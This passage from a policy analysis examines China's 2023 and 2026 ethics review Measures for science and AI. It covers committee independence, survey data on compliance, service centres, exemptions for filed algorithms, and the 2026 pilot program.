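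- algorithmic models, applications and systems with "the ability to mobilize public opinion or channel social awareness"
- "automated decision-making systems with a high degree of autonomy" for situations that involve safety or personal health risks

The item on public opinion concerns political control as much as safety, and it could cover a popular chatbot or news feed. The item on autonomy is closer to the usual concerns of AI safety, but whether it applies depends on where people will use the system. High capability alone does not put a general-purpose model on the list.

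Under Article 5, the organisation's own ethics committee must first identify whether a project is on the list. Zhou and colleagues called it unrealistic to rely on researchers and institutions to report projects themselves, since some will avoid review and others will report late or not at all. They also expected panels to apply different standards. Sichuan was nonetheless building a pool of experts with senior titles or doctorates, and Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Zhejiang and Jiangsu had begun similar work.

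### Registration and penalties

MOST runs a national registration platform. An organisation must register its ethics committee within 30 days of setting it up, and each activity on the reconsideration list within 30 days of its approval. By 31 March each year, it must report on the committee's work and on its listed activities. A November 2023 user manual for the platform has separate procedures for registering committees and listed activities, so the system was being set up when the Measures came into force.

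Registration shows the government who reviews research but does not let it stop a project in advance. Ordinary projects need not be registered individually, and listed ones go on the platform only after approval. Zhang and Lei made a similar criticism of the medical research database, because no authority reviewed the record of the gene-editing work that He Jiankui had submitted to it.

Articles 47 and 48 prohibit organisations and researchers from forging an approval, starting without one or going beyond what was approved. They also prohibit committee members from helping with forgery, abusing their power or neglecting their duties. The Measures set no fines of their own, so any penalty and any civil or criminal liability must come from other laws.

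Han Kun pointed to Article 112 of the Science and Technology Progress Law, which covers research that endangers national security, the public interest or health, or violates research integrity or ethics. Authorities can order the offender to correct the problem, and they can stop the work, recover public money and confiscate illegal gains. In serious cases they can name the offender publicly and, for a period, ban it from publicly funded research and from applying for research permits. Several of these penalties affect a university that depends on grants more than a private AI company with no public funding and no profit yet from the project, unless the company needs a permit or fears the publicity.

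### Institutions that review themselves

The system's main weakness is that the organisation that wants a project approved also sets up, houses and funds the committee that can reject it. The organisation is also the first to investigate violations within it, unless the organisation itself or its head is under suspicion. Those cases go to a higher authority or, if it has none, to the provincial science department.

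Internal review makes sense because colleagues understand the work, can ask for changes early and can follow it for years, and because provincial departments could hardly review every project that uses personal data. Hospitals have long worked this way. But Zhou and colleagues described committees that, before the Measures, approved applications without a real review because funding deadlines left no time for one. A product launch can create the same pressure.

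The ministries required organisations to protect their committees' independence and added three main safeguards. Each is weaker than it first appears:

- **Outside members.** The Measures set no minimum number, so one may be enough. At a meeting of five, a single outsider who votes against a project loses four to one. Two can block it.
- **Conflicts of interest.** Members must withdraw where the rules require it, but each committee writes its own conflict rules. The ministries did not state whether an employee whose bonus depends on a product has a conflict.
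- **Complaints.** Anyone may complain to the organisation or to the authorities, which gives outsiders a way around the committee. But outsiders may never learn of a project, because committees must publish their procedures and not their decisions.

Expert reconsideration is a stronger check because the government chooses the panel. It applies only to the seven listed activities, and only if the committee correctly identifies a project as one of them.

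### Evidence from practice

The best available figures come from Xia Ting, Wang Liqi and Ge Haitao (2026), in *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设*. A national biotechnology centre ran their survey between May and July 2024, five to eight months after the Measures took effect. It sent the questionnaire to institutions that had led major state research projects in biomedicine and public health since 2016. The person in charge of ethics review at each institution filled in one form, which covered ethics rules, committees, training, risk monitoring and cooperation with outside groups. The researchers kept 313 of the 386 replies.

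| | Universities | Research institutes | Health institutions | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the survey | 99 | 72 | 53 | 89 |
| Had ethics rules of some kind | 94.9% | 86.1% | 100% | 52.8% |
| Had an ethics committee | 86.9% | 77.8% | 100% | 19.1% |
| Committees with fewer than seven members | 11.6% | 16.1% | None | 76.5% |

Only 17 of the 89 companies had a committee, and 13 of those committees were smaller than required. More than 30% of the companies had never held ethics training. Yet 67 companies reported some mechanism for monitoring ethical risks, so most of them must have had no committee.

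Some of the 81 percent of companies may have been following the rules, because they may do no "sensitive" research or may commission reviews elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues noted that drug companies rely mostly on hospital committees, which concentrate on clinical trials and may miss earlier laboratory work. The 13 undersized committees are harder to excuse, because the minimum of seven members applies to every committee.

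The sample is also weak evidence about AI companies, because it came from biomedicine, where ethics review is oldest. AI companies could well be further behind. Zhou and colleagues wrote that most AI and big data companies had almost no ethics review or supervision, though they gave no figures.

This kind of questionnaire cannot show whether review works. The respondents were in charge of the activity they were describing and had reason to present it well. An institution could truthfully report having a committee that had never refused a project, changed a design or even met. To find out whether review works, researchers would need minutes, decisions and records of what happened to projects afterwards. In separate site visits, some institutions admitted to inconsistent standards, opaque procedures and gaps in follow-up.

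Alibaba's technology ethics committee is a more developed example from a large company. It has seven outside experts in technology, law and philosophy, alongside members of the company's research, legal and compliance teams, according to *Alibaba's CTO On Everything You Wanted To Know About AI Ethics*, an interview on Alizila, the company's own news site. That is far more outside expertise than the Measures require. But the committee's head, Cheng Li, was also Alibaba's chief technology officer, which made him responsible for the technology under review. Cheng called the committee a future "gatekeeper". When asked for examples of ethical practice, he described product features, such as hiding customers' phone numbers from merchants, and gave no example of a project the company had stopped.

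Local governments are filling in some of the detail. The Chongqing Science and Technology Bureau issued its guide in December 2024, and it took effect in February 2025. It includes forms for each stage from application to vote. Committee members must declare in writing, for every project, whether they have a conflict of interest, which makes the duty easier to check later. The form for describing a committee lists members' names, genders and fields but not their employers, so it does not show who the outside members are. The form that organisations must send the bureau each year covers their committee's budget, how often it met and how many projects it handled under each procedure, but not how many it refused.

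## The 2026 Measures: ethics review for AI and its first trials

The 2023 Measures let ministries write special rules for their own fields, and MIIT did so for AI. It posted a draft on 7 August 2025, available in English as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). Ten official bodies adopted the final text on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The public learned of it on 3 April, when Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported it. Under Article 37, the Measures took effect on the day of issue, so they applied before most of the people they bind could read them.

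### A new lead ministry and a revised draft

Under Article 29, MOST still coordinates ethics supervision across all fields, while MIIT takes charge of AI together with other departments. MIIT also interprets the 2026 Measures. Three of the ten issuers had no part in the 2023 Measures: the state planning commission, the central bank and the Cyberspace Administration. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, an article from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists all ten.

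MIIT knows the companies in which ethics review is weakest, and it has more influence over them than a science ministry that mainly funds research. But its main job is to help industry grow. Article 1 lists the healthy development of the AI industry among the Measures' aims, and the chapter on services and promotion comes before the chapter on who must set up a committee.

The ministries made several changes between the draft and the final text.

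| Subject | August 2025 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have an ethics committee | Organisations "with the necessary prerequisites" | Organisations that Article 4 of the 2023 Measures covers |
| Risks the applicant must assess | Those of intended use, misuse and abuse | Those of expected use |
| Review criteria | Five | Six, with privacy as a separate item |
| Service centres | No limit on combining roles | No centre may do both reviews of one project |
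| Laws named for penalties | One | Four |
| Local and sector rules | Authorities "shall" write them | Authorities may write them |

The second change matters most for safety, because a language model can cause serious harm in ways its makers never intended, for example when criminals use it for fraud or cyberattacks. The draft would have required applicants to assess such uses, but the official Chinese text of the final Measures mentions only the "expected application" (*yuqi yingyong*). Reviewers can still ask about misuse, because the list of application documents is open-ended, but applicants can now leave it out until asked. The ministries also dropped respect for intellectual property from the ethical principles in Article 3.

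### The six criteria

In 2023 the ministries gave algorithm reviewers a short list of qualities, such as fairness and reliability, but did not define them. Article 15 of the 2026 Measures instead lists questions for reviewers to consider.

| Criterion | What reviewers ask |
|---|---|
| Human well-being | Does the project have scientific and social value, and do the benefits justify the risks? |
| Fairness | Did the team choose its training data by reasonable standards, and has it acted to prevent bias, discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation"? |
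| Controllability | Will the system cope with open environments, extreme situations and interference? Can users control, guide and intervene in its basic operation? Does the team have plans for monitoring and emergencies? |
| Transparency | Does the team disclose the system's purpose, logic and potential risks, and use effective techniques to make it easier to explain? |
| Traceability | Do logs record enough about the data, algorithms and models to trace every stage? Do the staff have suitable qualifications? |
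| Privacy | Does the team adequately protect private data when it collects, stores, processes and uses them? |

"Algorithmic exploitation" (*suanfa yazha*) usually refers to delivery and ride-hailing platforms' use of software to set ever tighter targets for couriers and drivers. A reviewer could look for it by asking how a dispatch system calculates delivery times and whether a courier can challenge the result.

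An outsider could check the answers to some of these questions, such as whether logs exist and whether a user can interrupt a system. Others leave almost as much room for interpretation as the 2023 wording, since the ministries set no minimum level of robustness and did not define an "effective" way to explain a model. Article 4 calls for technical standards that might reduce that room, and SESEC expects many such standards.

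The controllability questions are also narrower than the 2021 Ethical Norms, which give humans the right to stop an AI system at any time. Reviewers ask about users' control over basic operation, but do not have to ask whether the developer could shut the whole system down. None of the six criteria deals directly with dangerous capabilities. A committee that feared a model could help someone make a weapon or evade its operators' control would have to raise this under the general balance of risks and benefits.

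### Service centres

Under the 2023 Measures, a company without a suitable committee had to commission another organisation's committee. The 2026 Measures offer a specialised alternative, the service centre. Under Article 11, a provincial authority or national ministry can set up a centre within an existing organisation. The centre must have full-time staff able to review AI projects and work under government supervision. It can carry out first reviews and expert reconsideration, and offer training and advice. The most likely customers are small companies, which are to receive more help with review under Article 5.

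A centre has no product of its own to launch, which should make it more independent than a committee of the developer's colleagues. The ban on doing both reviews of a project prevents a centre that missed a risk in the first review from checking its own work in the second.

However, the ban does not cover advice, so a centre could help a company design a project and then review the result. The ministries also did not specify who pays for reviews, and a centre that depends on fees has a reason to please its clients. Article 14 allows a centre to organise its work "with reference to" the rules for committees, so it is unclear whether the quorum and the two-thirds vote bind it.

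### The three-item list

The Measures come with a separate reconsideration list for AI, which has three items: human-computer fusion, influence on public opinion, and highly autonomous decisions where safety or health is at risk. These repeat the AI items on the 2023 general list almost word for word.

MIIT and MOST can change the list with other departments, and they may need to clarify the item on fusion systems, which covers strong effects on people's emotions. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) named emotional dependence as one of AI's growing risks. A companion chatbot can affect a user's emotions, but it is much less clear that a person typing into a phone forms a "fusion" system with it. If not, the chatbot needs expert reconsideration only if it falls under another item.

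### One project from start to finish

Suppose a private company without an ethics committee wants to build a news recommendation system that could sway public opinion. Its project would go through these steps:

1. The company commissions a service centre, and the project leader applies to it. The application explains how the algorithm works, where the data come from, how the team will test the system and who will use it. It also includes a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a signed promise to follow ethical requirements.
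2. The centre accepts the application and reviews it against the six criteria. It has 30 calendar days to decide, or longer in complex cases.
3. If the project passes, the company applies to the provincial authority for expert reconsideration. (A company owned by the central government would apply to a national ministry.) The authority can organise the panel itself or entrust the work to a different service centre. The panel examines whether the first opinion was lawful and reasonable, and the authority reports back within 30 days of receiving the application.
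4. The first centre makes the final decision on the basis of the panel's opinion. Article 24 gives no deadline for this step.
5. Once work begins, the centre checks the project at least every six months. If the ethical risks change significantly, the company must go through both reviews again.

The two reviews together take up to 60 days, excluding extensions, the preparation of documents and the final decision. This delay matters more to a team that updates its model every month than to one that spends a year building a system. The effect on a team that updates monthly depends largely on which updates the centre regards as a significant change in risk.

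The centre might instead send the project back for revision at the second step. *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, an article in the Geopolitechs newsletter, unofficially translates this outcome as "approval after modification", but the Chinese, *xiugai hou zaishen*, means "review again after revision". The company would therefore need another review after making the changes before it could start work.

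The ministries have added deadlines to the appeal procedure. The company has three working days to object to the centre's decision, and if the centre finds the grounds sufficient, it must decide again within seven working days. Three days is very little time for a small team to answer a technical objection, and the appeal still goes to the body that made the decision.

### When a filing can replace expert reconsideration

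China's internet regulator already requires companies to file certain algorithms and AI services with it. Under Article 26, a project may skip expert reconsideration if the government already supervises the activity through registration, filing or approval, and ethical compliance is a condition of approval or part of that supervision. Activities supervised this way include recommendation algorithms, generative AI and "deep synthesis" (the use of AI to create or alter text, images, sound and video).

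The news recommendation system could qualify under Article 26, which removes only the reconsideration. The service centre would still review the system, and its decision would stand without going to the provincial panel. The six-monthly checks would presumably remain too, because Article 25 requires them for every activity on the list.

SESEC says the exemption is meant to reduce paperwork and avoid duplication. That is reasonable if the other regulator examines the same ethical questions, but the ministries did not say which filing systems qualify or who decides whether a project is exempt. The exemption could also remove many of the systems covered by the list's item on public opinion, because recommendation and generative systems are among those most likely to influence public opinion. The effect is greater for a company with its own ethics committee, because no independent panel would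 examine the committee's opinion and the filing would be the only outside check.

### Two common readings of the Measures

Article 9 of the 2026 Measures requires organisations that work on AI to set up an ethics committee "in accordance with the relevant requirements of Article 4" of the 2023 Measures. Article 4 limits that duty to organisations whose research touches "sensitive" areas of ethics. Others that need ethics reviews "may" set up a committee, according to the Chinese text from China's Ministry of Science and Technology. Geopolitechs's statement that all universities, research institutions and companies that develop AI must set up committees is therefore too broad, as is SESEC's similar description.

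The ministries have not yet defined "sensitive", but the company in the example would have a weak case that a system on the reconsideration list is not sensitive and that it therefore needs no committee. Under Article 12, its project would still go to a service centre, but using a centre may not excuse the missing committee.

None of the Measures' 37 articles requires companies to submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, although Geopolitechs writes that they must. Article 26 is the only one that deals with filings, and it reduces the amount of review. A regulator could still demand proof under its own filing rules.

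### Penalties from other laws

The 2026 Measures contain no penalties of their own. Article 32 refers to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law, the Science and Technology Progress Law and other rules. Authorities must therefore find a breach of one of these laws or rules before they can punish anyone. This is fairly simple if a team collects personal data unlawfully or starts a project without approval. It is less clear which law a company would break if its system passed review with poor logs or a weak explanation of how it works.

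In October 2025, legislators added provisions on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. According to SESEC, these recognise AI's role in cybersecurity technology and aim to keep AI safe and prevent its unethical use. SESEC reads them as a call for a more specific mechanism to put ethical AI into practice, but mentions no new fine for skipping an ethics review. On that account, the amendment gives the review system political support but does little to help officials punish companies. It did not prompt the new rules, since MIIT had published its draft two months earlier.

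### The pilot of June to November 2026

MIIT announced a trial of the new system on 9 May 2026. It ran from 1 June to 30 November in provinces that already had national pilot zones for AI. According to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, each province was to nominate one or two cities and submit plans by 20 May. The cities would help organisations set up ethics committees, build service centres and review real projects, with existing guidelines on AI ethics risks as reference standards.

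*China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, described the pilot as "requiring" companies and research institutions to conduct reviews. But the duty to review had already applied since March, and the pilot was a way to find out how to conduct the reviews.

MIIT set targets of at least three expert reviews of high-risk projects and more than five technical standards. It also wanted a database of ethics risk cases, software tools for reviewers and a trial of certificates for companies' ethics management. Officials would use the expert reviews to help update the reconsideration list. Three reviews could reveal practical problems, such as a missing document or a panel without the right expertise, but they are too few to show whether different panels would reach the same decision.

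The incentives may also affect what the cities report. MIIT planned to check progress every month and evaluate a final report from each city. Regions that performed well would receive publicity and favourable treatment in policy and funding, so a city has a reason to report many completed reviews and few failures. The most useful figures would be the numbers of projects that reviewers changed or refused, which neither target covers.

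On 26 August, MIIT vice-minister Xin Guobin told a press conference that "multiple cities" were taking part in the pilot, but Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) did not name them. MIIT does not appear to have published a list of cities or any results by early December, which is unsurprising because the pilot had ended only days before.

### Other developments in 2026

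The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, plans to open its own service centre. A CAICT official said the institute would speed up this work in the second half of the year, according to MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026). The centre would both review AI projects and advise companies, a combination that Article 11 does not rule out. CAICT has more technical experience than most provincial bodies could quickly gain, but companies may find it hard to tell the institute's advice from the ministry's expectations.

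Reviewers are also starting to use AI. On 17 July Fudan University in Shanghai launched the second version of "Mirror", a system built on a language model that the university trained for ethics review. Mirror checks whether an application is complete, identifies risks, matches them to the relevant rules and drafts a report. The new version focuses on medical AI and is in use at the university and at a national healthcare AI base led by one of its hospitals. Fudan University's *Ethics Review Agent System "Mirror" 2.0 Debuts at WAIC 2026* (2026) stresses that the system assists committees and does not replace them. The announcement gives no figures for how often Mirror misses a risk that human experts would catch, which matters because a busy committee might adopt the draft report without checking it.

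In August a subcommittee of the national ethics commission issued guidelines for research on AI medical imaging. They are more specific than the six criteria. Xinhua reported that under the guidelines doctors make the final decision and nobody may treat an AI system's output as a final diagnosis. Participants can withdraw permission to use their data at any time, and researchers must not exaggerate a model's performance. A hospital committee can check a research plan against these rules much more easily than it can judge whether a model is "controllable".

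Two other initiatives have less direct effect on review. An action plan on international AI ethics governance, released in July under MIIT's guidance, asks each country to manage ethical risks throughout the life of AI systems in a way that suits its own conditions. MIIT intends to promote it through international organisations and cooperation with developing countries, according to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026). The 2022 Opinions had called for a national science and technology ethics society, and scholars founded one at Fudan on 27 November. It will work on research, training, standards and professional advice, according to Xinhua's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026). The China Association for Science and Technology supervises the society, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language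 report. The association also co-issued both sets of Measures, so the society is unlikely to become an outspoken critic of them.
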